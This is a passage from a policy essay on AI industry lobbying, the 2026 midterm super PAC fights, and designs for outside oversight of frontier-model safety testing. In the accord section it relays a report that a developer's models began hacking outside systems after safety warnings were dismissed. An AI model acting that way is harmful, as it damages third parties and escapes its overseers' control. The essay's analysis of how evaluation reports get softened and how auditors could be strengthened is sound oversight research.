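| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In both states, legislators passed a bill that could have kept a model off the market, but the final law requires companies to disclose what they are doing. Developers had wanted no state law at all, and advocates lost the strongest provisions. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its largest fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any of them.

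This does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture, which requires evidence that the stronger versions served the public better and that industry pressure caused the retreat. A governor who worried about driving companies out of the state might have made the same changes without hearing from a lobbyist. New York also kept a stricter reporting deadline than California's and added an office to oversee developers, so its law did not simply copy California's weaker one.

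### The fight over preemption

Developers who lose in state capitals can ask Congress to override the states. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing any AI laws for ten years. Putting the clause in a budget bill made it easier to pass, because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes. The clause's Senate supporters tied it to federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills.

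An unusually broad group opposed the provision, including unions, child-safety groups, musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Some did not care about frontier models but wanted to defend a state law of their own. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

Late that year, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again. On December 11, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, a phrase quoted by Bloomberg Government. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a later president can withdraw the order, so the industry still needed Congress to act.

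The proposals changed in 2026. The White House sent Congress an outline for a national AI law in March. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote against the ten-year ban, circulated a draft that combined preemption with new protections for children and artists. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm. Stan reports that Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national rulebook in November.

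Preemption failed partly because the developers were the ones trying to change existing policy. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy usually win in Washington, whichever side is richer. The developers had that advantage in California and New York, where the advocates needed a new law, but in Congress the existing policy was the state laws they wanted to override. The 2025 proposal also gave many groups a reason to oppose it at the same time. Blackburn's draft offered some of those groups what they wanted, which could leave safety advocates with fewer allies against a milder preemption bill.

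### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Its model was Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First followed a few months later to counter it.

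Bores, Leading the Future's first target, was running for Congress in Manhattan, in a Democratic primary that would in practice decide the seat. Fortune (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and that pro-safety super PACs spent $19 million for him. Sledge's total for the race is $21.3 million, lower than Fortune's $27 million because it covers only the two main networks rather than every pro-safety super PAC. Stan puts the same two networks at about $23 million, a difference from Sledge's figure small enough to come from rounding or later filings.

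Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher said on election night that he would not take direction from either AI company. In Tullock's lottery, $19 million against $8 million would have given Bores a 70 percent chance of winning, so a loss would not have been surprising. The lottery also describes this race poorly, because Leading the Future only needed Bores to lose, and it didn't matter which opponent beat him. The attacks may even have helped him. Piper (2026) wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, just before the vote, that Bores had gained support after being attacked.

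If the purpose was to frighten other legislators, the result was mixed. The legislator who wrote an AI law lost, and others who write such laws can expect the same treatment. But they can also expect a rival network to defend them, and the winner of the race held views similar to the loser's. According to The Intercept, candidates in the general election were competing to look more supportive of AI safety and regulation.

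The two networks then pulled back. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. This spending is unlikely to change who wins, but the Intercept reporters suggest that it may be buying a few friends. A few well-placed members of Congress can stop a bill. Spending on a sure winner is closer to the payments in a menu auction than to a campaign for votes, though the winner has no obligation to return the favor.

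Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. By Stan's count, its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who had entered the Senate in July after her brother Lindsey Graham died. Earlier or narrower counts give $4.1 million and $4.5 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

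The safety side had a mixed record too, based on the race results in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In Colorado, the Public First network spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of that state's AI law. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary, and he lost in November. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and she lost.

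### What moved the votes

Both networks' advertisements mostly avoided AI. Leading the Future funded a group that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another that praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai found the same contradiction in Public First's ads. Voters learned nothing about AI rules from such ads, so their votes are not evidence of what they think of those rules.

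The swing between the parties was also very large. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) measures the share of each group's general election money that went to the winning side. The shares were 3 and 4 percent for the main Republican super PACs in the Senate and the House, and 100 and 91 percent for their Democratic counterparts.

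A swing of that size makes any group that favors Republicans look incompetent. By Rouhandeh's count, pro-industry groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats over the whole cycle. A group that split its general election money in the same proportion, and matched the success rate of each party's super PACs, would have spent less than 40% of it on winners, whatever voters thought of AI. AI-skeptic groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats, so the same swing made them look effective.

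Win rates can overstate a group's influence. By mid-2026, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, but some may have won without its help. White shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Ballot measures are better evidence because voters answer one question, with no candidate or party label attached. According to Stan, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 such measures on the same day. These results are strong evidence of hostility to data centers but weaker evidence of support for rules on frontier models, because someone who fears a higher electricity bill may have no opinion about safety plans or audits. Legislators may not draw this distinction, which would help safety advocates.

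The best test would compare similar candidates in primaries, where they share a party, and ask voters whether they knew the candidates' positions on AI. The Manhattan race comes closest, but both candidates wanted stricter rules, so it could not show how voters choose between more and less regulation.

### How the theories do

Olson's theory explains Leading the Future well. A few donors have so much at stake that they gain by paying for a campaign that will benefit the whole industry. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. But Olson expected the largest members of a group to bear the cost, and Google, Microsoft and Meta are not among the network's main donors. They may be free-riding or prefer to lobby in their own name, as their spending in Washington suggests.

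The theory also explains why tens of millions of worried people have produced so little money. Guardrails Alliance's $400,000 is what one would expect from a latent group. Patrons have filled part of the gap, as have politicians such as Wiener, Bores and Rutinel, who are the kind of entrepreneurs Wilson described.

Olson's theory explains less about a divided industry. If the five developers in the testing example disagreed about the rule, their small number would make it easier for each to fight the others, but not for them to lobby together. Becker's model fits this contest better, because Leading the Future's pressure provoked Public First's. The two sides spent $27 million on one congressional seat, which went to a candidate backed by someone outside both groups. In Tullock's terms, most of that spending was waste. The ads it paid for rarely mentioned AI, so they did not even leave voters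 better informed.

The developers have gotten less for their money than the popular version of these theories suggests. They did not prevent laws in the two states that mattered most to them, and the Senate voted against them almost unanimously. But private negotiations that few voters followed made the state laws much milder between the first draft and the last. Public anger seems to have helped most in stopping a proposal that everyone could understand, and least in deciding the details of a bill. These four episodes are weaker evidence than the data Baumgartner's team had, which covered 98 issues for four years each, and other explanations fit each episode.

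### When a developer pays for the opposition

A countervailing group is an organized group that opposes another group's demands on the same rule. Public First meets that definition on preemption, and it competed with Leading the Future in the primaries. Whether it can also represent the public depends on what it does when the public's interest and Anthropic's differ.

Suppose one of the five developers in the testing example would test its models to strictness 3⅓ even without a law. A rule at that level costs it nothing extra and costs each of its rivals $44 million a year, so it has good reason to fund advocates who demand one. The public would get most of the $1.11 billion that such a rule is worth. Raising strictness from 3⅓ to 5 would give the public another $389 million but cost the same developer $56 million, so it would probably not support the increase.

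Anthropic's record is consistent with this pattern. The company gave SB 1047 lukewarm approval only after Wiener had weakened it, and it endorsed the milder SB 53. This does not prove a selfish motive, because a company that believed moderate rules were best would have acted the same way.

A donor can also influence a group without giving it orders. Bertrand and colleagues found that after a corporation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the corporation. A safety group that hopes for another gift may choose campaigns its donor will like and leave copyright, liability for accidents or limits on training larger models to others.

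Sledge reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be used on elections. Yet the nonprofit passed $24.3 million to super PACs. That money may have come from other donors, but outsiders cannot check because a nonprofit of this type need not name them. The condition also limits election spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and issue campaigns, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on elections.

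Even among philanthropists, few are independent of Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Both therefore have a financial reason to prefer rules that Anthropic can accept. But when they fund advocates of stricter rules, they act against that interest, which is better evidence of their sincerity than any statement.

Groups with other sources of money therefore matter more than one would expect from their budgets. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, wants a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would stop Anthropic as well as OpenAI from building it. Guardrails Alliance supported him (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Unions and child-safety groups can also oppose a bill without a developer's permission, and they helped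 defeat preemption in 2025, before Public First existed.

Stigler's objection to Galbraith, that two powerful rivals may settle at everyone else's expense, applies here too. By the end of 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they could accept the amended RAISE Act, and both wanted a federal standard. If they agreed on one that required disclosure and overrode stricter state laws, both sides would be spending money to support the same bill. Advocates who depended on Anthropic would then have to oppose their largest donor or go along with it.

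## What a third party could add to the testing of frontier models

Money from independent donors would let safety advocates disagree with Anthropic, but to check a developer's safety tests they would also need the results. Developers usually share detailed results only with testers they have chosen or agreed to work with. Tripartism would give a public interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the power to enforce. None of the main American and European arrangements for testing frontier models gives an outside group all three.

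Many tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or growing a dangerous virus. The results depend on how hard the testers try, because a model may fail a task at first and succeed on the fiftieth attempt, or succeed only with better software tools. A tester can therefore make a model look safer without falsifying any results, for example by making fewer attempts.

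An auditor hired by the developer can see whatever the contract allows, but it wants to be hired again. A government tester doesn't need the developer's money, though it may need the developer's cooperation. An independent public interest group has the most reason of the three to publicize a bad result, but it is currently the least likely to see one.

### An auditor the company chooses

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee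 of independent directors that receives reports from the other three.

The accord gives the auditor the narrow job of assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully approve a weak control that works as designed. The auditor reports to the company's directors, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

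The accord set no dates, but the White House published some in December, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027, so the auditors are due a month before the standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dates came out of a meeting between the companies and a federal task force, the kind of two-sided negotiation that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party to attend.

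Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but her objection is consistent with the accord's wording.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal duties. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On the day of the signing, Basu adds, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who could see the problem but nobody who could make the executives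 act, a job the accord leaves to the directors.

Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Being consulted gives these groups much less influence than a seat on the task force would, because officials decide when to consult them and can go ahead without an answer. The task force is also building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That would give officials more information, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

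### The government as tester

The US government's testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to share early versions of their models, and CAISI leads the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI is better able than a hired auditor to discover a suppressed result because it can run its own tests.

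CAISI is less able to act on a problem than to find one. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can also stop sharing its models, which gives CAISI a reason to be gentle.

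An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump canceled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text, and Newsday quotes him saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Developers may have lobbied for the shorter period, but Trump's stated reason would be enough to explain the change.

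The framework for these reviews was confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. An outside group that hasn't seen the framework cannot complain that the government skipped a test, because it doesn't know which tests the government planned.

### Europe's thousand participants

The European Union came closest to giving public interest groups a role, but only while it was writing the rules. Its AI Act sets legally binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society organizations, commented on drafts of the code between September 2024 and its publication in July 2025. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text.

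Developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that this gave the companies privileged access. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list, despite protests from civil society groups. The timing doesn't prove that the workshops caused the change, because the chairs may have concluded that such discrimination was a poor fit for a code about the most capable models.

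The code's safety chapter requires developers to send a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The public gets at most a summary of the report. Developers must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside researchers who test a released model responsibly and publish what they find. This gives outsiders some evidence, but only after the model is released.

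Unlike CAISI, the Commission can legally enforce its requests. It can demand documents, appoint experts to test a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. But the Commission chooses the scientists, and neither they nor any outside group can bring a case themselves if the AI Office does nothing.

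### Employees as the missing witnesses

State attorneys general enforce California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Only the attorney general can seek fines under California's law, and New York's gives private groups no right to sue. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they may redact trade secrets and details that threaten security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator who knows what to ask for can still find it.

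An employee is the person most likely to tell the investigator. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, and employees can sue over retaliation. The protection doesn't cover the staff of outside testing firms. New York's act has no equivalent section, so workers there depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

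Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but the law defines these mostly as things that have already gone wrong, such as a death after someone steals a model. A dangerous ability that appears only in a test would usually not count.

| Arrangement | Who sees detailed results | Who negotiates | Who can enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
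| White House accord | Developer, its auditor, its directors | Developers and federal task force | Nobody outside the company |
| CAISI testing | Developer and CAISI | Developer and government | Nobody |
| EU code and AI Act | Developer, its evaluators, AI Office | Nearly 1,000 participants on the code; developer and AI Office afterward | European Commission |
| California and New York laws | Developer and any evaluators it uses | Developer and state officials | State attorney general |

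### How a report gets softer

Suppose an outside tester asks whether a model can guide a novice through a hard step in growing a dangerous virus. The model succeeds in 2 of 20 trials alone and in 10 of 20 with extra software tools. The developer argues that the tools are unrealistic, and the tester, which hopes for more work, leaves those trials out. The report's 10 percent success rate is accurate for the trials it includes, but readers don't learn that the model succeeded in half of the trials with tools.

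A public interest group that received only a summary would learn that the model rarely succeeded. The full report would hardly help, because it omits the same 20 trials. To find the omission by counting, the group needs the plan that the tester wrote before starting and the records of all 40 trials. It should get both when the developer does, before the developer and the tester can negotiate over the wording.

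Under the accord, the auditor might find the missing trials if its contract covered the original records, but could report them only to the directors. CAISI could discover the ability by running its own trials with tools, but could not block the model's release. The European Commission could investigate and fine the developer, and California's attorney general could sue if the published summary was materially misleading, but both would first need a reason to doubt a report that looked complete.

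A right to sue helps a group only if it also has such a reason. Suppose softening the report would save the developer $60 million by avoiding a delay, but a forced correction later would cost it $200 million. Softening is profitable if the chance of a forced correction is below 30 percent. Suppose also that the group would have a 5 percent chance of noticing the omission from a summary and an 80 percent chance from the original records. If it noticed, it would have a 20 percent chance of forcing a correction by complaining to officials and a 70 percent chance by suing.

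| What the group has | Chance of a forced correction | Developer's expected gain from softening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | $60 million |
| Summary | 1% | $58 million |
| Summary and right to sue | 3.5% | $53 million |
| Original records | 16% | $28 million |
| Original records and right to sue | 56% | −$52 million |

With these invented figures, only the combination deters the developer. The records alone would be enough if complaints worked more than 37.5 percent of the time, so permission to publish a finding might sometimes replace a right to sue.

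A lawsuit can take years, while a developer may replace its model within months. In an American federal court, the group would also have to show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm is a risk of future catastrophe, though state courts can be more permissive about this requirement.

Workplace safety representatives in Victoria, Australia, can issue a provisional notice requiring an employer to fix a hazard, and the employer can call in a government inspector to confirm or cancel it. A similar notice for AI could require the government to repeat disputed trials within two weeks. A group that opposed every new model might send a notice each time, so the law would need to restrict groups whose notices repeatedly proved unfounded. Even a justified notice may delay the release of a useful model.

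### Designs that others have proposed

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied audits in fields such as finance and environmental protection. They recommended a national system for reporting AI incidents, which would help auditors decide what to examine, and a board to accredit and oversee auditors. Their main concern was that auditors usually cannot get access without a contract from the company.

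Independent researchers who probe a model for dangerous behavior can face lawsuits or suspended accounts under the developer's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise to protect good-faith research. Researchers could then produce their own evidence about released models, but they would still not see what the developer found before release.

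*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market of private regulators. The government would set the goals and license the regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. Competition could attract experts whom a government cannot afford. But it could also reward the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check results and withdraw licenses from regulators that fall short.

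California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, had a similar structure. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder" organizations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection from injury lawsuits. The bill would have given third parties a formal role but made it harder for injured people to sue, whereas tripartism adds a third party that can enforce the rules.

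These four designs draw on auditing, licensing and security research, and were not presented as tripartism. They concentrate more on information and expertise than Ayres and Braithwaite's plan does, and none would give a public interest group all three of tripartism's powers.

### Secrets, experts and money

Records of a successful test may contain instructions for a weapon, so a government could not simply give them to a campaign group. It could let the group nominate reviewers with security clearances, who would read the records in a secure room. One precedent is the American court that approves secret surveillance, which since 2015 has been able to appoint cleared outside lawyers to argue for privacy. But the government decides who gets clearance, so an administration could refuse it to critics.

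Secrecy also weakens Ayres and Braithwaite's check on the group itself, because that check depends on members seeing the deals their leaders make. Letting the reviewer publish a short verdict on whether the report matches the records would partly solve this. The verdict would not reveal how to grow a virus, and a rival reviewer could check it later.

Trade secrets seem easier to handle. A reviewer needs to know what the testers tried and how often the model succeeded, but not the model's code or training methods. Consumer advocates in electricity cases often sign confidentiality agreements to read a company's files. But OpenAI could fairly object if a group that takes money from Anthropic asked to read OpenAI's test results. Barring groups that take money from any developer would answer that objection but might leave few groups to choose from.

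Few people can design a good test for a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. The EU code makes an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, which shows that its drafters expected a shortage. Comparing a test plan, a set of records and a report takes less specialized skill than running the trials, so a small group could do it. The group would need experts to judge whether the planned tests were too easy.

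The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

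The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central fund mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a model's abilities. The experiment is still strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, as the accord does.

A levy on developers could pay for both the auditors and the public interest group. Fees from listed companies and brokers already fund the US board that oversees corporate auditors. If the accord's six companies each paid $5 million a year, the levy would raise $30 million, at least 15 times the budget of a typical state utility advocate in 2009. The law would have to fix the amount in advance so that a developer could not pay less after a bad report, but developers could still lobby the legislature to cut it.

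### Who picks the group

If officials choose the group, they may choose a docile one. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on the day Trump signed the accord, he said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. He named no candidates. The article also reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift is a good reason not to let a president choose all the board's members, though it doesn't show that a board would favor OpenAI.

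An alternative is to accredit several rival groups and assign them to models at random. Suppose that, in the softened report example, the group has the original records and the right to sue, but the developer has an even chance of persuading it not to act. The chance of a forced correction falls from 56 to 28 percent, and softening the report becomes profitable again, with an expected gain of $4 million. If two groups receive the records and the developer must persuade each separately, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one will stay active. The chance of a correction is then 42 percent, and the developer expects to lose $24 million.

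The second group adds this protection only if the two groups decide independently, which is less likely if they share a donor or hope to work for the same developer. An accrediting body would therefore have to check who funds each group and where its reviewers have worked, as well as whether they understand the tests.
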